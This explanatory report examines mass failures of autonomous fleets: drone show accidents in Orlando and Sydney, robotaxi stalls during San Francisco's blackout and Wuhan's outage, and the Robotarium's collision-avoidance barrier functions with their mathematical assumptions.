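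The drones did not rise in even layers as planned because nobody had sent them the launch file containing the final flight paths. As they moved to the first picture, they shifted position and height and collided. Many fell, and one flew towards the audience and hit the boy in the face and chest. His parents said he needed open-heart surgery (Fox News, 2025). The failure affected about 48 drones, roughly a tenth of the fleet, based on the NTSB's count of drones recovered or presumed lost in the lake.

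The missing file explains the collisions. Two other mistakes brought the boundary closer to the spectators. The show was rotated 7 degrees from its planned position, and the hard fence rotated with it, ending up too near the audience. The crew had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

The NTSB gives no distances for the first error, but a rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres. If the fence setting is the distance a drone may overshoot before its motors stop, the second error adds 4 metres. In the worst direction, the two errors would together narrow the empty ground by 16 metres, about a third of a strip 49 metres wide.

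The same misalignment moved both the show and the fence that was supposed to contain it. One layer of protection should still work when another fails, but here a single error weakened two. The green status lights gave no warning either, and evidently did not depend on whether a drone had received the right flight paths.

It is still unclear how much the fence errors contributed to the injury. The preliminary report does not establish whether the fence cut the motors of the drone that hit the boy, or whether a correctly placed fence would have stopped it in time. By early December 2026, almost two years after the accident, the NTSB had not published a final report or named a probable cause.

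After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and let the show finish. The pilot said this was safest for the audience, given the steps needed to pause the show, the work of recovering the drones and the paths they had to fly. As at Docklands, drones that leave their timetable may collide on the way home. The remaining drones finished and landed without further trouble. But the fence was still in the wrong place, and there was little reason to be confident about the next formation, since the pilot can hardly have known yet why the first drones had collided.

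Under the 2026 waiver, the pilot would not have had this decision to make. The crew must land the show immediately if two drones collide and do not enter a normal failsafe response, or if three drones hit the hard fence. If five or more behave abnormally, the pilot must hold the show and land. At Lake Eola, an immediate landing would probably have put much of the fleet in the water, but that is better than more drones falling near children.

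These conditions are much more specific than those in the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2021) for the same company, which relied on the fence and boundaries the company had described in its application. Sky Elements has held several waivers, and it is unclear which one applied in Orlando. The FAA does not say whether the accident prompted the stricter terms. It has since allowed the company to fly at the Universal Orlando theme park again, according to WOGX's *Universal Orlando drones*.

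Sky Elements proposed allowing more time on site, training its pilots further, and having the chief pilot or a deputy confirm before each show that the crew has completed every step. A second person might well have noticed the missing file. An automatic check that keeps a drone on the ground until it has the right flight paths would be even better, because it works as well five minutes before a show as an hour before.

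### Sydney: two accounts of one evening

At 7.30 pm on 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay for "Star-Bound", a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. They had formed a double helix when some began to fall. *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* (Cove, 2026) reports that 89 came down, 83 in the water and six on boardwalks and a bridge. No injuries were reported. The crew regained control of the main fleet and landed it safely, according to *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (Inavate, 2026).

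The operator, SkyMagic, said that an unexpected change in radio conditions after take-off made the positions of some drones less accurate, and those drones began failsafe landings (SBS News, *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, 2026). It said that some ran into the geofence, shut down and fell into the water, but that none escaped the safety boundary. According to SkyMagic, the problem had not appeared in testing, rehearsal or the checks just before take-off.

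The account is plausible. If interference disrupts the satellite signals or the corrections from the ground, a drone's position error can grow from centimetres to metres, which is more than the gap between neighbours in a tight formation. Such a drone endangers those around it, so it makes sense for it to leave the formation and land. A check before take-off can't rule out a later change.

SkyMagic has not identified the source of the interference. Nelson (2026) reports in *Earth-Bound* that Dyfan Rhys, the company's head of operations, said early indications showed no foul play, though the company was still looking at all possibilities. SkyMagic's statements also do not explain why the change affected 89 drones but not the other 900 or so in the same airspace.

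Nelson quotes a report by the broadcaster ABC in which a witness described "cascading failures" and hearing drones smash onto the concrete marina 10 to 20 metres away. The witness said the drones looked far outside their zone and one fell within metres of people in the witness's group. The festival's organisers told SBS News that, to their knowledge, no drone had landed outside the exclusion zone.

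Both accounts could be true. According to the NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney 2026*, the authorities had announced restrictions on wharves as well as on the water for show nights, so a drone could hit a walkway and still be inside the zone. If spectators stood at the edge of the zone, it could also land a few metres from them. SkyMagic would then be right about the boundary, but there would have been almost no margin between the drones and the crowd. To settle this, investigators would need to map where the six drones landed, where the zone ended and where people were standing.

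The organisers cancelled the remaining drone shows and replaced them with fireworks. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation into the "water and ground collisions", using interviews, video and flight data. It classified the accident under both data-link problems and collisions with terrain, which is consistent with SkyMagic's account but does not confirm it. The ATSB expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and had not published its report by early December.

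### When the emergency landing is the hazard

Putting the fence in the right place and checking it is a fairly simple remedy for the problem in Orlando. The problem in Sydney is harder to fix if SkyMagic's account is right, because that would mean the drones followed their safety rules and some still hit places where people walk.

Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that engineers should treat emergency landing as a basic part of an autonomous aircraft's operation. An aircraft can't pull over like a car. Mejias and Roberts want it to find possible landing places, choose the one with the lowest risk to people, and get there even with a fault. A typical show drone can't see who is below it, so planners have to make that choice beforehand by keeping every part of the flight area over water or closed ground with enough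 room around it.

Operators can also catch a stray drone earlier with Skybrush's "bubble fence", a small sphere that moves with the drone's planned position. If the drone stays outside its bubble for longer than a set time, it carries out a failsafe action, which can include shutting off its motors. For example, a drone 120 metres up might veer towards the crowd, accelerating at 5 metres per second squared, with an ordinary fence 40 metres away. It would reach that fence at 20 metres per second and, if its motors stopped there, land 99 metres beyond it. If a bubble fence stopped the motors after 2 metres, the drone would be moving at only about 4.5 metres per second and would land about 24 metres from its planned path, well inside the ordinary fence.

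The bubble offers little protection against positioning faults, since a drone may calculate that it is inside its bubble when it is not. The bubble could also make a failure that affects many drones worse. At Docklands, a tight bubble fence set to stop the motors could have dropped hundreds of drones, many of them onto the wharf. Skybrush warns that small tolerances increase the risk of false alarms, and it tells users never to fly close to people with the hard fence on. The FAA requires a hard fence at the Texas shows, so safety there depends on how far away the spectators are.

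The American rules also have a gap when many drones land at once. The FAA does not count a drone as behaving abnormally if it carries out a failsafe response as intended, for example after losing satellite positioning. Dozens of drones could therefore land themselves without reaching the limit of five that requires the pilot to put the show on hold. Other conditions might still end the show, such as three drones hitting the hard fence or the positioning signal being lost for more than a minute, but drones falling from 120 metres would reach the ground long before the minute was up.

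Sky Elements must report its failsafe landings, collisions and injuries to the FAA every quarter. The reports could show how often failsafe landings happen, which can't be learned from either accident. But the FAA asks for the quarter's total, and a total of 89 could mean that the drones came down one at a time over three months or all on one night.

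## San Francisco 2025: robotaxis waiting for human answers

A dispatching system sends each robotaxi, or driverless taxi, to its own passenger, so a fleet of them is not a self-organising swarm. But the cars run the same software, share the same streets and request help from the same small group of people when a situation is unclear. A single event can therefore leave hundreds of cars waiting for answers at once.

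On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, and some blocked emergency crews. These cars did harm by standing still, whereas a drone's failsafe can hurt people by bringing the drone down among them.

### The question at the dark traffic light

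Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, then waits for an answer. The assistants do not drive the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they reply to specific requests, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

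That may be enough on a normal day, because cars usually get confused at different times. Outsiders cannot check, though. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that he asked seven American companies how often people help their cars, and all seven refused to answer.

Shortly after the blackout, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced the confirmations in its early days "out of an abundance of caution." They had worked in smaller outages.

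### Two accounts of the evening

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city replied two weeks later with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. The following account combines the two.

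| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark, and the cars cope | |
| 2:20 pm | | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other crews in |
| about 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| about 5 pm | Requests for confirmation surge, and answers slow down | |
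| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | |
| 6 to 8 pm | | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

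A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some of them must have stopped more than once to produce over 1,500 stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook the stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, as did Local News Matters when it reported that more than 1,500 became inoperable. The average is 1.9 stops per car that entered the area, but Waymo has not said how many cars stopped at least once.

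Not every stop blocked an intersection. The Commission counts any stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, and Waymo points out that its total includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of those crossings would not have involved a long stop.

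The total counts each stop once, whether the car blocked the street for two minutes or forty. Waymo keeps the durations and locations confidential, so the city cannot work out which stops mattered. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company's representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand, which agrees with Waymo's figure of just under 4% of stops. Waymo adds that some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city found at least four.

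City staff identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A quarter of them involved several cars. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers also received about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

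SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout. It also believes its numbers are too low because staff were too busy to write reports. Both points are fair, so nobody can reliably estimate the total delay. But timestamped dispatch records document the three obstructed emergency crews, which makes those cases the firmest evidence of harm.

The backlog of questions explains only part of the table. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way well over two hours before the requests surged. Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, probably because the cars still had to reach a parking place or a depot, often through more dark intersections. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing that its protocol is to make sure riders reach their destinations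 safely. This rule is considerate to each passenger, but it kept more cars in the blackout area for longer.

### How the queue grows

As a hypothetical example, suppose 600 cars are on the road and the helpers can answer 100 questions a minute. On a normal evening, each car sends a question about every 10 minutes, so the helpers receive about 60 a minute. They keep up, and the cars hardly wait.

Now the lights go out, and each car sends the helpers a question after every 2 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the helpers would get 300 questions a minute, but they can handle only 100. Waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue stops growing when 200 cars are still driving, since together they send 100 questions a minute. The other 400 stand still, and at 100 answers a minute, each waits about 4 minutes.

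More generally, suppose *N* cars each drive for *T* minutes between questions, and humans give *c* answers a minute. If *N*/*T* is greater than *c*, then *cT* cars are driving, *N* − *cT* are waiting, and each wait lasts about *N*/*c* − *T* minutes. The following figures are for 600 cars and 100 answers a minute.

| Driving time between questions | Questions per minute if no car waited | Cars waiting | Length of each wait |
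|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | almost none | almost none |
| 5 minutes | 120 | 100 | 1 minute |
| 4 minutes | 150 | 200 | 2 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 300 | 400 | 4 minutes |
| 1 minute | 600 | 500 | 5 minutes |

If each car went from asking a question every 10 minutes to asking one every 7, an operator would notice little change in the waiting times. The trouble starts abruptly at one question every 6 minutes, and by one every 4, a third of the fleet is at a standstill. Months of prompt answers are therefore poor evidence that the helpers could cope with a blackout.

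The queue also forms quickly. If all the cars went at once from sending a question every 10 minutes to sending one every 2 minutes, about 250 would be waiting two minutes later. The change in San Francisco was more gradual, since the cars managed for hours before requests surged. But Waymo then took almost an hour to suspend the service.

The figures in the example are invented, and Waymo has not published the real ones. If all 70 assistants answered questions and each answer took 30 seconds, they could handle 140 questions a minute across all cities, so the example's scale is at least plausible. But the 30 seconds is a guess, and some of the 70 have other duties, such as dealing with emergency services after a collision.

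A bigger fleet doesn't have to mean a longer wait. If Waymo doubled both the cars and the helpers, *N*/*c* would stay the same, and so would the wait. The pool of helpers fails when all the cars need it at once, and a blackout causes this by making them all request help with the same problem in the same hour.

Much of the public criticism concerns other features of remote help. Senator Markey's office objects that half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, where a one-way message typically takes 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 within the United States. Delays of that size can matter when one robot is steering around another, but a 4-minute wait is about a thousand times longer, and moving every assistant to California would not shorten it.

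The order of the answers may also matter. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If five of them are lined up at a dark traffic light and a helper answers the last one first, that car still cannot move, and the answer may be out of date by the time it reaches the intersection. Smith suspects that companies treat each car as independent when they should treat the line as one problem. He was speculating, but Waymo has since told the city that it created a kind of triage system for deciding what to deal with first.

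### Stopping as a failsafe that harms others

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the standard example has always been a car that stops on the shoulder or somewhere else outside the traffic lanes. A car waiting at an intersection for a human answer does not fit this example, because it is still in a traffic lane.

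Smith wants the industry's standards to set a minimum for what counts as handling a situation without a person. If a car simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs at level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car copes alone. The distinction affects how many people a company has to keep available, because a car that can always get out of the way by itself can wait for a helper without doing much harm.

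An ambulance got stuck behind a Waymo car, a real case similar to the imaginary one in which courier robots kept an ambulance crew out of a hospital. Emergency staff called Waymo about the car at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. At the Grant Avenue fire, the city messaged driverless-car companies at 5:32 to avoid the area. At 5:53, a dispatcher who wanted a car removed was still on hold with Waymo.

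In both cases the crew needed a person at Waymo to undo what the failsafe had done. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The event that stopped the cars therefore also made it harder to get them moving. San Francisco's dispatchers had already had trouble with the same hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

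Waymo's usual safety figures cover crashes, so they leave out harms like that to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. At the hearing, Waymo's government relations director, Michael Magee, said that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. That may well be right, and it is an important benefit.

### Alerts, blackout flags and faster phone calls

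Waymo has made two technical changes. An internal alert now goes off when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that a car at a dark signal in a marked region doesn't need to contact remote assistance (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

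The flag is better than the alert because it reduces the number of questions, while the alert only shows that there are too many. In the example with 600 cars, the queue disappears if the flag makes two out of three questions unnecessary. Without the flag, the company would have to triple its number of helpers within minutes to get the same result. Taking 400 cars off the road would also work, but they would have to drive somewhere first.

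The flag removes a human check at the intersections where Waymo once thought one was necessary. That check was never perfect, and Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant. But one setting now affects every car in a region, so if someone marks the wrong area, or forgets to lift the flag when the power returns, all the cars there may make the same mistake. Waymo has not published results that show how well its cars drive under the flag.

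A blackout flag also covers only one question. After an earthquake, cars might meet rubble, burst pipes, closed bridges and police officers waving them back, and each would raise new questions. The flag has to reach the cars, too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo attributes the stops to slow answers, not lost connections, but in a worse disaster a car could lose its link when it needed the update.

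California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rules require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains. The cars then have two minutes to leave, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

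The 30-second threshold for answering the phone is clear, and the 53-minute call exceeded it about a hundredfold. But a dispatcher who gets through at once may still need a remote assistant to move the car, or a driver who has to cross a gridlocked city. The two-minute limit comes closer to what a fire crew needs, and it will be hardest to meet when the streets are full.

San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, test them in exercises with local agencies, and disclose the number, length and location of their stops. The last request seems the most useful, because without knowing how long stops last, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its changes have worked. Waymo argued in January that the blackout raised no issues that the Commission needed to address in its current rule-making. SFCTA reports that at the March hearing, Waymo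 would not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity.

### Wuhan 2026: a hundred cars at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Police said nobody was hurt, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stalled cars.

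Wang Zhen reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour an automated voice cited a "network issue". The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another passenger pressed the emergency button, reached a person within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

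The police's term "system failure" explains little. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), states as fact that the connection to the cloud failed and that this triggered a rule telling the cars to stop where they were, but it names no source. The theory fits the message Lu heard but remains unconfirmed.

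If this explanation is correct, Wuhan had a different problem from San Francisco. Waymo's cars could still reach the helpers but had to wait their turn, and most of them drove on by themselves. The Apollo Go cars would have all lost their connection at about the same time. Neither more helpers nor a flag sent over the same connection would have made a difference. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that the designers of the "safe stop" may not have considered how it affects traffic when many cars use it at once.

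China has drafted a remedy for the problem in both cities. According to the Phoenix article, a mandatory national standard, completed in June and awaiting approval, would require cars to rely on their onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This is the right aim, because each car's safety would no longer depend on the shared link and the shared pool of remote helpers. But the standard will be hard to meet everywhere. A car on an elevated road may have no shoulder to pull onto, and if a hundred cars look for a safe place to stop at the same moment, some will head for the same spot.

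The Chinese authorities responded to the outage by suspending new permits for level 4 vehicles in April, so no company could add robotaxis, start a new test or expand to another city, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Baidu's service in Wuhan was also closed, while its rivals kept their existing services running. Regulators had previously frozen permits for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

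The freeze ended gradually after a review of the industry finished in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that by early August people could order Apollo Go cars again in three districts of Wuhan, though users in one district found that no car accepted their orders. In October, China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reported that the carmaker Xpeng had won permission to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou.

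Neither the government nor Baidu had published the cause by late July. In September, FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or explained what it had changed. So a rival whose cars also stop when they lose their connection cannot learn from Baidu's failure whether its own fleet has the same defect.

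## The Robotarium: a mathematical rule that keeps robots apart

The Docklands drones stayed apart only while they kept to their timetable, but control engineers have developed rules that don't need one. Many times a second, a robot compares its distance from each neighbour with the speed at which the two are approaching, and brakes early enough to avoid a collision. A mathematical proof shows that robots following one family of these rules never collide, as long as certain assumptions hold.

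The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, uses a mathematical rule to keep its robots apart. Researchers and students elsewhere upload programs that control a group of robots, and the laboratory runs the programs on real machines and sends back data and video. A program may be carelessly written or even malicious, so the robots have to stay safe whatever goal it gives them.

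### Strangers' programs on real robots

*The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes an arena of 130 by 90 centimetres with up to 20 wheeled robots. Each robot weighs 60 grams, costs about $60 to build and moves at up to 10 centimetres per second. A webcam above the arena tracks the robots 30 times a second. Users' programs run on the laboratory's server, which sends the robots their commands by Wi-Fi, so the laboratory can correct any command before a robot receives it.

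The server first simulates a new program 50 times, with random errors in the robots' positions and movements, and adds up the energy the robots lose in collisions. The program's safety score is 1 − *D*/*D*<sub>max</sub>, where *D* is the damage, measured by this lost energy, and *D*<sub>max</sub> is the most damage the laboratory will accept. A program whose scores are positive, both for the group and for each robot, may run unmodified, even if it caused a few light bumps. By default, though, software called a safety filter changes any command that would lead to a collision.

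Letting some programs skip the filter is reasonable for such small robots. At top speed, each has about as much energy as a paper clip dropped from three centimetres. 50 simulated runs would be far too little evidence to let a delivery robot skip it.

Some experiments could not have run without the filter. A team from the University of Texas at Dallas had six robots form a hexagon, and a team from the University of Illinois had five robots meet at a point while a sixth tried to prevent it. Both teams' programs treated robots as points without size and had no collision avoidance. The filter also covered the hostile robot, which could try to prevent the meeting but could not ram the others.

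### A margin that must stay above zero

The filter in the 2016 Robotarium treats robots as if they could change speed instantly, which is nearly true at 10 centimetres per second. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) develops a version for robots that need time to brake.

Suppose two robots are a distance *d* apart and approach each other at a closing speed *v*. They can brake at *a*₁ and *a*₂, and they must never come closer than a required gap *D*. If both brake as hard as they can, the closing speed falls at a rate of *a*₁ + *a*₂, and the robots come closer by *v*²/(2(*a*₁ + *a*₂)) before it reaches zero. They are therefore safe as long as

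*d* − *v*² / (2(*a*₁ + *a*₂)) ≥ *D*.

For example, two robots might be 1.0 metre apart and approaching each other at a combined 1.5 metres per second. Each can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and they must stay at least 0.2 metres apart. They travel a combined 1.5²/4 = 0.56 metres while braking, so they need 0.76 metres in total, which is less than the 1.0 metre they have.

Wang and colleagues rewrite the same condition as a margin *h* that must not be negative:

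*h* = √(2(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*d* − *D*)) − *v* ≥ 0.

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the robots can still stop in time, and *h* is how far their actual closing speed is below it. In the example, the limit is 1.79 metres per second, so *h* is 0.29.

It is not enough to check that *h* is positive, because a robot that speeds up at the last moment may leave no time to brake. The filter therefore also limits how fast the margin may shrink:

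d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*³.

This is the control barrier condition, and a function *h* for which the robots can always satisfy it is a control barrier function. The engineer chooses the positive number *γ*. The smaller the margin *h*, the more slowly the condition allows it to shrink. At zero it may not shrink at all, so if a pair starts with a margin of zero or more, its margin never becomes negative.

The choice of *γ* determines how early the robots brake. If *γ* is 1, the two robots in the example must immediately brake at a combined 1.65 metres per second squared. If *γ* is 50, a combined 0.47 is enough for the moment, but they will have to brake harder later. At *h* = 0 they must brake at their maximum of 2 metres per second squared.

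### Changing each command as little as possible

Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the ones closest to what the program asked for. If the program asks robot *i* for the acceleration *û*ᵢ, the filter finds the accelerations *u*ᵢ that minimise

Σ ‖*u*ᵢ − *û*ᵢ‖²

while satisfying the barrier condition for every pair and keeping each robot within its limits. When no collision threatens, the answer is the program's own commands, unchanged. In the example with *γ* = 1, if the program wants both robots to keep going at the same speed, the filter makes each brake at about 0.83 metres per second squared.

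The condition is linear in the accelerations, so this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. A central computer is still slow when the group is large. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a laptop took 12 milliseconds per update for 20 robots and 238 milliseconds for 100. In 238 milliseconds, two robots closing at 1.5 metres per second come 36 centimetres nearer.

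In the decentralised version, each robot solves its own small problem, which took about 8 milliseconds even in a group of 100. Two robots must then divide, without negotiating, the duty to avoid each other. Wang and colleagues divide it in proportion to braking ability, so robot 1 takes the share *a*₁/(*a*₁ + *a*₂). A robot that can brake at 3 metres per second squared takes three-quarters of the duty when it meets one that can manage only 1. They had demonstrated this in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) with one Magellan Pro robot and three Khepera III robots. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) proposes dividing the duty by auction instead.

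A robot can also ignore neighbours beyond a certain distance. If the robots in the example have a top speed of 0.75 metres per second, that distance is 2.6 metres when *γ* is 1 and 1.1 metres when *γ* is 50. An engineer whose robots have short-range sensors can therefore choose a larger *γ*, but the robots will then brake later and harder.

### When a robot cannot satisfy all its neighbours

A robot in a crowd must meet a separate condition for each neighbour, and sometimes no command meets them all. Wang and colleagues have the robot brake to a standstill then, but the ordinary margin does not guarantee that braking is safe.

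Suppose one of the two robots in the example is parked and the other approaches it at 1.5 metres per second. The closing speed is the same as before, so *h* is still 0.29. But the calculation relies on both robots' acceleration, so the parked robot would have to back away. If it stays still, the other robot, which needs 1.13 metres to stop, will hit it.

Wang and colleagues therefore derived a stricter margin, which is positive only if both robots can brake to a standstill without coming too close to each other. They proved that a robot using this margin, with emergency braking as a fallback, stays safe even when its conditions contradict each other. But when two simulated robots crossed paths, the filter changed their commands for longer with the stricter margin (5.4 seconds) than with the ordinary one (4.5 seconds). A third version, which relaxes *γ* when a robot has too little freedom,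 changed them for only 2.9 seconds but does not guarantee that a permitted command exists.

### Robots that try to collide

Wang and colleagues tested the filter with programs that would cause collisions without it. They placed 20 simulated robots in a circle and told each to drive straight to the opposite side, so all of them met in the middle. Every robot got across without a collision, with or without a central computer, though crossing took much longer without one.

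Eight real Khepera III robots then swapped places in a confined area. They drove straight towards their targets, slowed down and swerved in the middle, and had all arrived after about 15 seconds. In another experiment, a leader and four followers drove past fixed obstacles, and their formation changed shape where necessary. At the Robotarium, ten robots swapped places with the filter switched on.

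These tests are harder than ordinary operation because they force the robots into conflict, but the tests were few and used small groups of robots. The eight-robot experiment also used the ordinary margin, without the emergency braking that makes the guarantee complete.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that each robot has accurate positions and speeds, knows how hard it and its neighbours can brake, reacts without delay, and has neighbours that do their share to avoid collisions. The table shows what happens to the two robots in the example, which have 1.0 metre of space, when one of these assumptions fails.

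| Situation | Distance they need |
|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 0.76 m |
| Both robots brake 0.2 seconds late | 1.06 m |
| Each robot's position is wrong by 15 cm, so they seem farther apart | 1.06 m |
| The floor is slippery and each brakes at only 0.6 m/s² | 1.14 m |
| Only one robot does its share | 1.33 m |

A delay of 0.2 seconds is enough to break the guarantee. The robots travel 0.3 metres towards each other before they start to brake, and they end up 0.14 metres apart instead of 0.2. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, they collide. An engineer who knows the longest possible delay can allow for it with a larger gap, but the delay on a radio link may have no firm upper limit.

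Wind or a weak motor can make the braking figure wrong. The filter would not have saved the Docklands fleet when the wind was strongest, because the motors had no thrust to spare for avoiding other drones.

The Robotarium's existing filter had the same limits, since it did not account for slipping wheels or lost radio messages. In *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed*, Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019) present a version that tolerates a range of such disturbances, which they tested in a long-running experiment. They report that hundreds of people had used the laboratory for thousands of experiments, and they considered the new filter key to operating it without human supervision.

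The proof also treats time as continuous, while computers act in steps. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2017 rule with emergency braking in a simulation. Close to 100% of the robots avoided collisions, but not all, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the time steps caused the failures. The margin may be another cause, because the formula they give uses the ordinary margin, while Wang and colleagues proved emergency braking safe with the stricter one. A simulated robot could therefore have hit a parked neighbour, as in the example, even without time steps.

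### Deadlock: everyone safe, nobody arriving

In their survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), Garg, Zhang and colleagues distinguish safety, meaning that something bad never happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. The barrier condition guarantees only safety, so a group of robots that never moves still satisfies it.

Two robots that meet head-on can end up in a deadlock. Each program commands its robot to drive straight ahead, and the filter slows both robots until they stop at the required gap. Standing still is now the permitted command closest to "forward", and neither program commands a sidestep, so the robots stay there until someone intervenes or a program changes its command.

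In Wang and colleagues' method, each robot detects a deadlock on its own by checking whether it is standing still when its program commands it to move. Every stuck robot then shifts to its left, and the group begins to circle clockwise, like cars at a British roundabout. A random sidestep might not help, because two robots can move to the same side and block each other again.

This works if the robot still has some permitted movement. If its neighbours leave it none, it has to wait. Robots can also get into a livelock, in which they keep moving around one another without getting closer to their destinations. The filter cannot rule this out because it has no information about the robots' final destinations.

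In a warehouse, a deadlock may only cause a delay. In the hospital doorway, where each courier robot stopped for the one in front, the robots would have satisfied the barrier condition while blocking the ambulance crew. An engineer can add the doorway to the filter as a forbidden area, but the filter will not protect anything the engineer leaves out.

### Neighbours that do not cooperate

The Robotarium's server can enforce cooperation because it filters every robot's commands. On a pavement, a robot may meet another company's robot, whose software it cannot check. That robot can cause trouble without being hostile. In a simulation in *Agree to Disagree* (2026), Jardine and Givigi gave seven robots different target distances from one another. The group drifted apart because each robot kept moving towards a spacing that its neighbours were not set to keep. The simulation tested flocking, in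 which robots also try to stay together, but robots that use different safety gaps can misjudge one another in a similar way.

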